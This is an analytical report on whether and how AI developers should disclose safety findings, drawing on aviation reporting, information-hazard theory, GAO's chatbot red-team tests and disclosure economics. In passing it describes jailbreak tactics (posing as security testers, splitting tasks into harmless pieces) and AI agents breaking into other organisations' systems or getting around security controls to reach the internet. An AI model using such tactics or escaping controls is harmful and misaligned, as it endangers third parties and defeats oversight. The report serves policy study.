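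Many security researchers were annoyed that the report left out technical indicators, known as indicators of compromise (IOCs). One consultant complained in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* that Anthropic "didn't give defenders a single IOC". The British researcher Kevin Beaumont made the same complaint to CyberScoop and added that the attackers' techniques were all off-the-shelf. According to an article on Digitpatrox, the news site BleepingComputer asked for technical information and got no answer. The article also quotes another researcher, who called the whole thing "marketing guff".

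The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that if two companies are attacked from the same computers with the same tools, the second can recognise the campaign using indicators from the first attack. US and allied government agencies had recently published such indicators for a different Chinese espionage campaign. Anthropic's report included none, so an organisation that read it couldn't tell whether it was a victim.

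Beaumont's complaints partly offset each other. If the attackers used common tools, many security teams could already detect those tools and had less need of a list of indicators. Such lists also go out of date quickly, because attackers can rent new servers. But without one, the teams couldn't connect an intrusion to this campaign, so they couldn't tell who was behind it or how worried to be.

Anthropic doesn't seem to have answered the critics directly at the time. SC Media partly defended the company, calling the technical details valuable for threat modelling (working out how an attacker might proceed). It added that victims may need to finish their own investigations before they speak, and that governments coordinate carefully before they blame anyone. But it wanted the specific claims independently verified. Anthropic's September 2026 report included indicators for many cases, as the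 critics had asked, although the company may have had other reasons for the change.

The 2025 report may have been more useful to other AI developers than to network defenders. The attackers got Claude to cooperate by pretending to be security testers and splitting the work into harmless-looking tasks. Another developer that read this could look for the same tactics among its own users without needing the attackers' internet addresses.

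Public cases of another defender using the report to catch someone are hard to find. This is only weak evidence that nobody did, because security teams rarely announce such things. Anthropic had disrupted the campaign before it published the report, and could have done so without telling the public. Stopping those attackers was therefore a benefit of detection, and any benefit of the report has to come from what other people did afterwards.

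### A disclosure that led to action

The events of July 2026 are better evidence. Anthropic searched its test records only after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack on Hugging Face, and within three days it found the three break-ins by Claude.

The order and speed of these events strongly suggest that OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's search. If so, the disclosure led Anthropic to discover harm it had missed for nearly three months, and three organisations could then repair their systems. This is a short chain of events with no comparison group, but each event is specific and dated, unlike the evidence for most claims about the benefits of disclosure.

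A private call from OpenAI to Anthropic might have had the same effect. But a publisher doesn't need to know who could use the information. OpenAI might have thought to call Anthropic but not a small testing company or university laboratory with the same mistake in its setup.

### What aviation learned from confidential reports

The aviation industry has tested whether people can learn from mistakes without naming who made them. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a ridge, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly done the same thing on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots but had no regular channel for warning pilots at other airlines.

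In 1976 the US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which pilots, air traffic controllers and others report mistakes and close calls. NASA runs the system because pilots did not trust the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can take away their licences. NASA's analysts remove the names, warn the responsible organisation about urgent hazards, add the reports to a public database and publish a monthly bulletin. In most cases a pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days escapes the penalty, but this protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

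The scheme therefore publishes lessons while keeping people's identities confidential. The Dulles crash suggests that a company must at least share its lessons outside the company. It doesn't suggest that the public had to know about United's near miss, since a message to other airlines might have been enough.

It is hard to say how many lives the reporting scheme has saved, because there was no similar airline industry without it for comparison. Flying became much safer in the following decades, but the government also responded to the Dulles crash by requiring airliners to carry devices that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground. Training, engines and navigation improved as well.

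Airlines learned without public blame, while the face-analysis companies seemed to need it, and the difference may lie in who suffers from the fault. A pilot who ignores a warning about a ridge may die, so the information alone is enough to make her act. A company whose software misjudges darker-skinned women loses little until someone embarrasses it over the fault. AI developers are in both positions. They have strong reasons of their own to stop agents from breaking into other companies' computers, so a confidential warning may be enough there. Publicity probably matters more for faults that mostly hurt people who aren't their customers.

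Anonymity would also be harder to keep than in aviation. Thousands of pilots fly the same aircraft, but only a few companies train the largest models, and an account of 700 agents attacking a software platform would identify OpenAI. California's annual summary of its confidential reports will be too slow, and perhaps too general, to serve the same purpose as NASA's bulletins.

Public collections of AI failures exist, notably the AI Incident Database, which gathers accounts of harm largely from the press. Researchers have used these collections mainly to sort incidents by type and cause. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured whether a database or a reporting scheme made later incidents rarer. The number of entries can't show this, because it also depends on what share of incidents people report.

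### How to measure the effect

A good experiment would vary publication while keeping everything else the same. An independent group could find several hundred faults in models from different developers, such as bad medical advice in a particular language, leaving out anything too dangerous to publish. It would report every fault privately to the developer, then assign each one at random to one of these conditions:

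- the group tells nobody else for six months
- the group also sends the fault confidentially to all the other developers
- the group publishes the fault after 45 days and names the developer

The group would not tell developers in advance which faults it would publish, because the prospect of exposure might be enough to make them act. After 90 days it would retest every model, including those of developers it had never named. It would use the original prompts and a hidden set of new ones about the same fault, to detect whether a developer had fixed its model's responses only to the published wording. After six months the group would publish everything.

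The main result is the difference between the share of published faults that developers fix and the share of private ones. If publication raises the share from 50% to 75%, the group would need about 55 faults in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If publication raises it only to 60%, the group would need nearly 400 in each. Faults in the same model aren't fully independent, so the group would actually need somewhat more. Comparing the confidential condition with the private one would show whether other developers fix faults simply because they learn about them, without public pressure.

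Fixing a fault prevents little harm if users rarely encounter it, so developers would also need to report how many relevant requests they receive. If 10,000 people a month ask about a drug interaction and the rate of dangerous answers falls from 4% to 1%, the fix prevents 300 dangerous answers a month.

Threat reports need a different design, because it would be wrong to withhold an attacker's addresses from possible victims for the sake of an experiment. A developer could always send these indicators to security teams immediately, and randomise only whether the public report appears at once or a month later. The teams would record each intrusion they found using the indicators, and the date. These records would show how much the indicators helped. Comparing cases with immediate and delayed reports would show whether publication led anyone else to find attacks.

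## Which findings are too dangerous to publish in full?

The security objection to disclosure is that it sometimes helps attackers more than defenders. For example, if a developer publishes the exact prompt that got a chatbot to explain something dangerous, rival developers can test their own models with it, but anyone who wants the dangerous answer can use it too.

### Information hazards and the value of a fix

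The philosopher Nick Bostrom named these risks in his 2011 paper *Information Hazards*. Some of his categories show why removing technical details from a report may not make it safe. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may be enough for a skilled person to start work without the details. An attention hazard comes from pointing to something that is already public, because people who would misuse it may not have noticed it.

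In their 2020 paper *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe asked when publication is worth these risks. The answer depends on whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they could use it. It also depends on how many people would work on a defence, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to spread. Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers against simply borrowing the conclusions of computer security. Publishing a software flaw often favours defence because the vendor can write a patch and send it to users, but no patch can stop people from trusting a familiar voice on the telephone.

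An invented example shows how much depends on the fix. Suppose attackers would carry out 100 attacks over the next year if a finding stayed secret:

| | Attacks prevented | Attacks enabled | Total attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding stays secret | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Published, fix available | 30 | 10 | 80 |
| Published, no fix | 5 | 10 | 105 |

Publication enables 10 attacks whether or not defenders have a fix. Overall, it reduces the total number of attacks by 20 if they have one, but increases it by 5 if they don't.

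A fix may also exist and reach few people. If s is the share of the fix's extra benefit that arrives in time, publication prevents 5 + 25s attacks, and it reduces the total when:

5 + 25s > 10

So s must be above 20%. A developer that can correct a model on its own servers may get s above that level within a day. But replacing an encryption method in the world's banks, phones and power stations takes years, so s would stay close to zero for a long time.

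Counting attacks also treats them all as equally bad. If each of the 10 enabled attacks did more than three times as much damage as each of the 30 prevented ones, publication would do more harm than good even when a fix is available. A small chance of helping someone make a biological weapon can therefore outweigh a lot of help in preventing fraud.

Developers can also publish part of a finding. Suppose a fix is available, and the developer publishes the warning and the fix but not the method of attack. Partial publication might enable 2 attacks instead of the 10 that full publication would enable. It might also prevent 27 instead of 30, because some defenders need the method to test their own systems. The total would fall to 75 attacks, compared with 80 under full publication.

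### What GAO withheld about four chatbots

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts audits and investigations for Congress, published part of a finding in November 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that in spring 2026 its investigators got ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to provide information that could help someone plan an attack. They tested two of the chatbots on a mass-casualty attack and two on an attack on the electrical grid. All four chatbots' safeguards reacted at some point, but the investigators got past them and had a plan from each chatbot in under 12 hours.

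GAO withheld the prompts and the methods that defeated the safeguards. It named the four chatbots but labelled the results "Platform A" to "Platform D", so readers can't match a result to a company. According to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*, GAO withheld this information because disclosure could help others reproduce the tests.

GAO said the information the chatbots gave "wasn't new", which reduces the data hazard, but the attention hazard remains. A person who had never thought of planning an attack with a chatbot could get the idea from the headline. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of technology and cybersecurity, said there was "rigorous internal debate" about whether to release the research. He told Cybernews that staying quiet would have been like "putting your head in the sand".

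The companies objected mainly to how GAO had run the tests:

- Anthropic said GAO had no baseline, meaning no comparison with someone who lacked a chatbot, and so couldn't measure how much the chatbots helped. It also objected to comparing models that had faced different scenarios, as FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports.
- OpenAI said ChatGPT had refused many requests or offered safer answers, and asked GAO to clarify which details came from the chatbot and which from the investigators.
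- Google said GAO had tested earlier models.
- SpaceXAI, which operates Grok, said that GAO had used paid US accounts, which it considers less risky than free or foreign ones.

GAO agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials for statistical significance and that the tests didn't support comparisons between platforms, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk. It also accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful, but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its work. GAO still claims in its summary that the chatbots produced plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months", although "weeks or months" is an estimate because the tests had no comparison group.

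OpenAI's objection is harder to assess because GAO withheld the conversations. Investigators combined the chatbots' answers with outside sources and their own experience, and an experienced investigator might turn a vague answer into a workable plan when a novice might not. GAO referred OpenAI to the description of its methods, but without the conversations, readers can't tell which parts of the plans came from the chatbots.

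Readers also can't check whether the chatbots have improved. OpenAI reran the requests behind 325 responses on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and said the new model generally refused more often and offered safer alternatives. OpenAI judged that three of the original responses had fallen short of its policies, and said the new model refused the prompts behind them. If those three were among the 325, the failure rate was under 1%, though GAO needed only a few useful answers. All four companies said they had strengthened their safeguards since the spring, but GAO did not independently verify OpenAI's test.

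GAO was right to withhold the prompts. The prompts could work again on the same models or, with small changes, on newer ones, and most readers don't need them to understand the result. The case for hiding which chatbot gave which answer is weaker. The names would save an attacker little time in choosing a chatbot for a particular kind of plan, since all four failed within 12 hours. Fairness is a better reason to withhold the names, because a single test of each chatbot can't support a ranking.

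However, anonymity reduces the pressure on each company. In the audits of face-analysis software, the companies that auditors had named improved a great deal. Unlike GAO, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, named each chatbot in the results of its March 2026 study of ten chatbots. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that Perplexity assisted would-be attackers in 100% of responses and Meta AI in 97%, while Claude discouraged them in 76%. A parent or school could use those figures to choose a product, and so could an attacker, though an attacker would soon discover the same thing by asking the chatbots.

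The argument about methods continued after the chatbots were named. SOFX's *Eight of ten AI chatbots assisted teen users planning violent attacks* reports that several companies disputed the findings or said they had since updated their products, and that OpenAI called the methods adversarial tactics designed to get around safeguards. The companies gave GAO similar replies.

GAO's secrecy may also have made repairs harder, because the prompts it should keep from the public are the ones a developer most needs. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* says that in October, several months after the tests, a senior Anthropic official asked GAO for any additional detail it could share "so that we can reproduce the results". Anthropic had evidently not yet received everything it wanted.

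### An attack on encryption that nobody can run

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack some of the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two encryption standards the US government chose to protect data against future quantum computers. Both rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Anthropic published four papers on the subject and described one result as a quantum algorithm that is faster than any earlier method on large enough problems.

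"Eventually" is the important word. Cryptographers compare methods partly by how quickly the work grows as keys get larger. Suppose, to simplify, that an old method takes 2ⁿ steps for a key of size n and a new one takes n¹⁰⁰ steps:

| Key size n | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2²⁵⁶ steps | 2⁸⁰⁰ steps |
| 1,024 | 2¹⁰²⁴ steps | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps |
| 4,096 | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ steps | 2¹²⁰⁰ steps |

The new method is much better for the largest keys but useless for the smallest. These formulas are invented, but Anthropic's result follows the same pattern. At the key sizes people use, the new attack needs far more computation than existing attacks, which already need far more than anyone has.

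Anthropic said in its announcement that the results "do not have practical, real-world consequences for today's security systems", according to The Block's *A complete nothingburger* (2026). It had tried and failed to turn the attack into a practical threat. It still called the standards two of the strongest available, but said the result had lowered its long-term confidence in the lattices they use, which have extra algebraic structure for efficiency. The other three papers increased its confidence in lattices without that structure.

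Independent experts largely agreed. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers formed that month, published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) on the same day and called the scale of the attack "galactic". Otto reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (2026) that, by the group's estimate, the attack would need at least a 302-digit number of quantum operations. CIRG expected other researchers to improve the attack soon, but didn't know whether their improvements would make real systems any easier to break. It advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far less effort.

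One reviewer told NPR, which receives money from Anthropic, that the result was a surprise "as a theoretical matter". Vinod Vaikuntanathan, an MIT computer scientist and CIRG member, said people would trust cryptography more if the best AI models had tried to break it.

Shevlane and Dafoe's criteria made full publication easy to justify. Attackers can't use the method, defenders get years to choose other designs, and outsiders can check the proofs. CIRG recommended several precautions that don't depend on a further breakthrough, such as combining schemes based on different mathematics and designing systems so operators can replace a scheme quickly.

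The events before publication went less smoothly:

| November | What happened |
|---|---|
| 16 | Anthropic sends drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government |
| Middle of the month | Researchers hear about the finding after a workshop at MIT |
| 26 | *Nature* publishes a story speculating about a cryptographic breakthrough |
| 28 | *The Guardian* reports that AI companies are holding back major findings |
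| 29 | An Anthropic engineer links to CIRG's new website, which adds to the speculation |
| 30 | Anthropic publishes the papers and CIRG publishes its assessment |

By then some people on social media were falsely claiming that a model had broken RSA, the older method that protects much of the internet (Martin, 2026, *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*). Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had seen a draft, tried to calm the rumours by posting that the result didn't concern RSA and didn't appear to affect major cryptocurrencies. After publication he asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left the reassurance to "random folks like me".

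In *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, Knodel (2026) put more of the blame on commentators, who she thought should have waited for the papers. But the public had no announced date to wait for. Once Anthropic had shared the drafts, it should have expected the news to leak and prepared a short statement about which systems were unaffected. That statement would hardly have helped an attacker.

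One reason to delay a reassurance was that an early one might have been wrong. In July, Anthropic had published an improved attack on a deliberately weakened version of another encryption standard, AES. Claude developed that attack in about a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct, according to Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate*. Models may increasingly find results faster than people can check them, which would lengthen the period of partial secrecy and make leaks more likely.

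Anthropic also published an attack in July on HAWK, an experimental signature scheme. Its developers withdrew it from the US standards competition the next day, and no production system needed changing. A working attack on a standard already in use would be much harder to handle, because millions of devices could need updating. Spies can also record encrypted messages now and decrypt them later, so even a perfect replacement would not protect messages they had already collected.

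### Telling some people before others

Between silence and full publication, developers have several ways to share a finding with a limited audience:

| Channel | Who sees the full finding | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinated disclosure | Whoever can fix the flaw, and sometimes a coordinator | Usually a full account after a fix or an agreed deadline |
| Report to a government institute | The institute's staff, and perhaps other agencies | A summary, or nothing |
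| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Participating member companies | Usually nothing |

Coordinated disclosure suits flaws that someone is clearly responsible for fixing. In October an AI scan found a bug that could crash Bitcoin Core, the software that runs much of the Bitcoin network. Its developers confirmed the bug and released patches before anyone announced it. A publication deadline stops developers from using the process to keep a flaw secret. Project Zero, Google's team of security researchers, normally gives vendors 90 days to release a patch.

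Lattice mathematics has no owner who can issue a patch, so Anthropic had to choose whom to tell. CIRG now offers to advise on that choice and could help a company decide which users need an early warning, but its members take part as individuals and can't compel a laboratory to publish. Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* reports that CIRG urged AI companies to keep working with cryptographers and disclose new findings responsibly.

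Government institutes can see more than outside researchers usually do. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute test models for developers under voluntary agreements, sometimes before release. In September 2025 OpenAI said it had fixed two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent within one business day of CAISI privately reporting them. This is a good use of confidentiality because the developer could act at once and the public learned about the flaws afterwards.

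Governments can also publish advice while keeping the underlying finding confidential. On 2 December three US bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries "that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use", but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Anthropic said the results in its papers had no practical consequences for today's systems, so the agencies may have had other findings in mind.

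On its own, their warning doesn't help a bank decide which system to replace. The NSA separately gave more practical advice, telling operators of the government's most sensitive networks to find and remove several unapproved encryption methods. An operator can follow that instruction without knowing how an attack works, but nobody outside the government can judge whether the urgency is justified.

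In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced an information-sharing agreement that all its members at the time had signed: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement covers exploitable flaws in AI models, threats to those models, and worrying new capabilities. If a trick gets past one company's safeguards, the others can test it on their own models before many attackers learn of it.

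The agreement's weakness is that it leaves out some developers and outside researchers. xAI, which developed Grok, was not a member when the Forum announced the agreement, and neither were Cohere and AI21 Labs, two of the three companies behind the 2022 joint statement. A university researcher studying the same flaw wouldn't receive the report either. Antitrust law also limits what rivals can tell each other. Since the reports are confidential, outsiders can't count them or see whether a company that received one changed anything.

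GAO could have used these channels to limit the drawbacks of its secrecy. It could have given each company the full record of its own chatbot's test, then asked CAISI to repeat the attempts on current models and publish only how many succeeded. The public would have learned whether the safeguards had improved without seeing the prompts.

### When security becomes an excuse

A company can call a finding dangerous when the finding is mainly embarrassing. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the largest version of its language model GPT-2 for about nine months because it feared misuse, then released it after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. Some critics dismissed the delay as publicity, and outsiders had no good way to tell whether the critics were right.

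That problem is worse for findings than for models, because readers may not know that a company has withheld a finding. Governments are tempted to withhold findings too. After the Medicare breach, an Australian official proposed asking OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual consent, although the affected portal was already offline. GAO has no product to sell, so its decision to withhold details deserves more trust than a developer's would, but withholding them could also have spared it some criticism of its methods.

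An outside reviewer could check a redaction by comparing the full finding with the public version and asking what an attacker would gain from each missing detail:

| Withheld detail | Possible security reason | What the reviewer could check |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that defeated a safeguard | Anyone could copy them | Whether they, or close variants, still work on any available model |
| The product's name | Attackers could choose the weakest product | Whether the products differ enough to affect that choice |
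| Number of attempts and successes | Usually weak, since a rate contains no instructions | Whether the figure would change what an attacker does |
| A victim's name | The victim may still be vulnerable | Whether the victim has fixed the flaw and wants to stay anonymous |
| The date the company found the fault | Hard to think of one after a fix | Internal records of who knew and when |

The reviewer would need the raw test results, the ability to run tests on the current model, and a list of everyone the company has told about the finding. Without that list, a company could claim it was waiting for a fix when it had never told the people who could make one. The reviewer would also need to check whether the withheld details are already easy to find elsewhere, because withholding them would then protect nobody. Attention hazards are an exception, since a public fact can become more dangerous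 if a famous company points to it.

A reviewer's expertise matters as much as their access. A lawyer can check dates and emails, but it takes a biologist to judge whether a paragraph would help someone make a pathogen. The reviewer also needs the freedom to disagree in public. Apollo Research has some of this freedom under its agreement with OpenAI. A reviewer could say "the company withheld the failure rate and I found no security reason for it" without revealing the rate.

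A reviewer who looks at redactions one at a time can miss a pattern. Suppose a company has 20 flattering findings and 20 unflattering ones that experts consider equally dangerous, and it publishes 15 of the flattering ones but only 5 of the unflattering ones. Each decision to withhold might look reasonable alone, but the difference suggests that danger wasn't the only reason. Companies have been willing to publish flattering claims that attackers can learn from, such as the claim that a model can find thousands of software flaws, which shows them what is possible.

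Redactions should also expire unless the reviewer renews them. A prompt that no longer works on any available model, or a flaw that every user has patched, may be safe to publish a year later. The reviewer might keep renewing the redaction indefinitely for instructions that would help someone make a biological weapon, but the company would have to justify the redaction each time. The reviewer could also publish the number and age of the redactions it had renewed.

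## What commercial and legal reasons keep findings unpublished?

Developers often keep facts such as failure rates and incident dates private for commercial and legal reasons, even though these are of little use to an attacker. This is a little surprising because, according to a well-known argument in economics, nearly every company would publish such facts voluntarily.

### Why silence should collapse

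In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately explained why a seller can't easily hide bad news by staying silent. Suppose three AI developers have had 0, 5 and 10 incidents. Buyers prefer developers with fewer incidents, and they know the three numbers but not which developer has which. If nobody publishes, buyers assume the average for each:

| Who has published | What buyers assume about a silent developer | Who gains by publishing next |
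|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5 incidents | The developer with 0 |
| The developer with 0 | 7.5 incidents | The developer with 5 |
| The developers with 0 and 5 | 10 incidents | Nobody |

The last developer can stay silent, but buyers have already worked out its number.

The argument assumes that every developer has counted its incidents and that buyers know this. Suppose instead that there are 30 developers, ten each with 0, 5 and 10 incidents, and that half of each group never looked for incidents, but buyers can't tell which half. The developers that looked and found 0 or 5 publish. The 20 that stay silent are the 15 that never looked, who average 5 incidents, and the five that looked and found 10. Buyers therefore assume that each silent developer had 6.25 incidents, the average for the group, so the five that found 10 look much better than they are.

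Reporting incident counts can put a careful developer at a disadvantage. A company that detects 80% of its 10 incidents can report 8, while a careless rival that detects 20% of its 20 incidents can report only 4. Buyers who compare the two reports will choose the rival. A developer can partly correct this by publishing how hard it searched, as Anthropic did when it reported its three break-ins.

The process also depends on publication costing developers little, and a moderate legal risk is enough to stop it after one step. Suppose lawsuits and bad press cost any developer that publishes as much business as three extra incidents would. In the first example, the developer with 0 incidents still publishes. The developer with 5 would now do as badly as if it had 8, which is worse than the 7.5 that buyers assume if it stays silent, so it doesn't publish.

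Finally, buyers must treat silence as a bad sign, and people often don't. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a laboratory game in which one player could reveal or withhold a number. The other players weren't suspicious enough of silence, and players with bad numbers took advantage by withholding them.

Some commercial pressure favours openness. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that a company can start a "Race to the Top" by publishing its safety methods and risk analyses. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes asking recruits who joined because of a particular practice to say so to the companies they had turned down. He claims that those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that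 candidates may praise a practice to show that they would fit in, which would mislead rivals about how much it matters. Recruitment also rewards companies only for publishing what attracts recruits, which may not include a frank account of a badly run test.

### Research that companies allegedly held back

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Seven current and former research scientists told the newspaper about a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and a review process that required researchers to persuade several colleagues that a paper should be published. One employee claimed that the company had stopped a paper that compared its Gemini model unfavorably with OpenAI's GPT-4. The company also allegedly withheld a paper about weaknesses in ChatGPT because publishing it might have looked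 like retaliation.

A person close to DeepMind replied that it doesn't block papers about security flaws and routinely publishes them after giving the affected company time to fix the flaws. The embargo looks like ordinary protection of commercial methods. Blocking an unfavourable safety comparison would be much harder to defend, but the claim that DeepMind did so comes from anonymous sources, and outsiders haven't seen the paper.

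OpenAI faced a similar complaint about its research on jobs and the economy. WIRED reported in December 2025 that the company had become reluctant to publish work on AI's economic harms, and that at least two members of the research team had left. One was the economist Tom Cunningham, who told colleagues that the team was drifting from research towards advocacy. OpenAI replied that the team does rigorous work on disruption as well as benefits. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff after Cunningham left that the company should build solutions to hard problems as well as publish research on them.

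The allegations against Meta concern virtual reality, not AI models, but they describe in more detail how lawyers can affect research. In September 2025, current and former employees gave Congress documents about studies of children who used the company's headsets. They alleged that lawyers had screened, edited and sometimes vetoed the studies. In one case, researchers in Germany interviewed a teenager who said adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother in virtual reality, and a manager allegedly ordered the researchers to delete the recording.

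Meta called the allegations a false narrative built from selected examples, and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, since the start of 2022. It also said that privacy rules require companies to delete data collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent. Those rules could justify deleting the recording, but they wouldn't prevent researchers from reporting, without identifying anyone, that they had heard of such a case.

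The best-documented case from 2026 is OpenAI's decision not to disclose that its agents had hijacked a German wiki, because the company confirmed the episode and defended its choice. Companies also leave out figures that would be safe to publish. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that Anthropic's draft prospectus omitted the company's spending on safety research. Anthropic had earlier disclosed that safety work took about 6% of its AI research computing in a sample week in July, but that figure can't show a trend and doesn't include salaries.

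### Are warnings of danger a form of marketing?

Some critics complain instead that AI companies are too eager to publicise danger. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, dismissed calls for a slowdown as fearmongering by a "Doomer Industrial Complex", according to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun, who directs Open Markets Institute Europe, warned against letting the companies form a "safety cartel". Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, told the same publication she found it suspicious that American companies asked for slower development just as cheaper Chinese models were undercutting them. Both accept that many of the safety concerns are sincere.

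These critics say a company could profit from warning that its model is dangerously powerful, because the warning advertises the model's power to customers and investors and can draw attention away from more awkward subjects. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of human extinction was displacing discussion of present dangers such as military use.

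Warnings can also help a company win rules that burden its rivals. If a law required audits costing $20 million a year, a developer with revenue of $20 billion would pay 0.1% of it, while a start-up with $100 million would pay 20%. Lawmakers can exempt small companies, as California did for some duties, so safety rules needn't have this effect. Limits on chip exports more clearly burden competitors. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that in November Amodei supported three bills that would tighten these limits. He says the aim is to stop authoritarian states from building powerful AI first, but the limits would also make it harder for Chinese companies to compete with his own.

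Amodei (2026) acknowledged the criticism in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing in September that Anthropic had warned of risks and supported regulation even when people accused it of hype or regulatory capture. The companies' main defence is that they have made real sacrifices. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks (pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of data). He called this a substantial delay in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

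Dozens of Anthropic engineers had already moved from capabilities work to safety and security, and more than 100 others were following, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the state of the art before using it for research into making future models more capable.

OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one of them got around security controls and reached the internet. Hours after Amodei's announcement, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, notes that both companies have acknowledged the competitive disadvantages of slowing down. OpenAI's delay is weaker evidence of voluntary sacrifice than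 Anthropic's because it followed an incident, and Amodei stressed that Anthropic's did not.

*Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the software blog Tech Trenches, is skeptical of Anthropic's training delay, pointing out that nobody outside the company saw the original training date or can check when the work resumes. New versions of Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models came out on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading, so the delay affected a future product rather than the ones it was selling. Anthropic's shares rose by more than 10% on the day it announced the delay, but a stock index was adding the company that day and funds that follow the index had to buy, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay.

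A sacrifice is good evidence of sincerity only if a company that cared only about money would refuse to make it. A newly listed company might accept six weeks' delay to win the trust of customers and lawmakers. Anthropic's earlier decision to hold back Mythos is somewhat better evidence, since it kept a finished product from most customers for four months, from February to June. The content of a disclosure also matters. Admitting that a company's agent broke into a government website, and that the company waited 30 days to tell anyone there, is better evidence than warning that "our next model may be too powerful," which is close to an advertisement.

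### Lawsuits and the FTC inquiry

A published finding can help a plaintiff prove what a company knew. Suppose a developer reports in March that its chatbot gives dangerous advice about combining two medicines in 4% of conversations. In June a patient follows the advice and falls ill. US rules of evidence generally allow her lawyers to quote the report to show that the developer knew of the danger. Without it, they would have to show that the developer should have foreseen the danger. If the developer did nothing between March and June, a jury might also award punitive damages.

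US courts usually don't let a plaintiff use a repair as proof that a company was negligent before making it, because allowing this would discourage repairs. But many courts don't extend this protection to the investigation that led to the repair, so explaining a fault may expose a developer to more legal risk than fixing it.

Companies have good grounds for this fear. When dozens of US states sued Meta in October 2023 over harm to young users, they relied partly on its unpublished internal research. Some of that research had leaked, and a court can order a company to hand over the rest, so keeping a finding private gives only partial protection. Never doing the study protects a company more, so liability can reduce research as well as publication. A company can also gain more protection by involving lawyers so that it can claim the work is confidential legal advice. The documents that Meta's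 employees gave Congress reportedly included advice to do this.

Whether publication has led to lawsuits against AI developers is less clear. California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack after the company reported on it, but Hugging Face had already made the attack public, so California might have sued even if OpenAI had published nothing. Eight state attorneys general had also sued OpenAI in October under consumer protection laws, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

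Lawmakers could protect reports without protecting companies from liability. In US aviation, the accident investigation board publishes its conclusions. A plaintiff seeking damages can't use the board's report as evidence, but can still prove the same facts from other records. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei argues that complying with AI legislation should not shield a company from liability. Keeping companies liable would preserve their incentive to take care, but also some of their incentive to keep findings unpublished.

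The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating AI companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. The inquiry covers unfair or deceptive acts and could end in civil penalties, according to The Pulse of NH's *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). In October the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies. A source told Axios that the agency wanted marketing material and documents on incidents and safeguards, and planned to question top executives.

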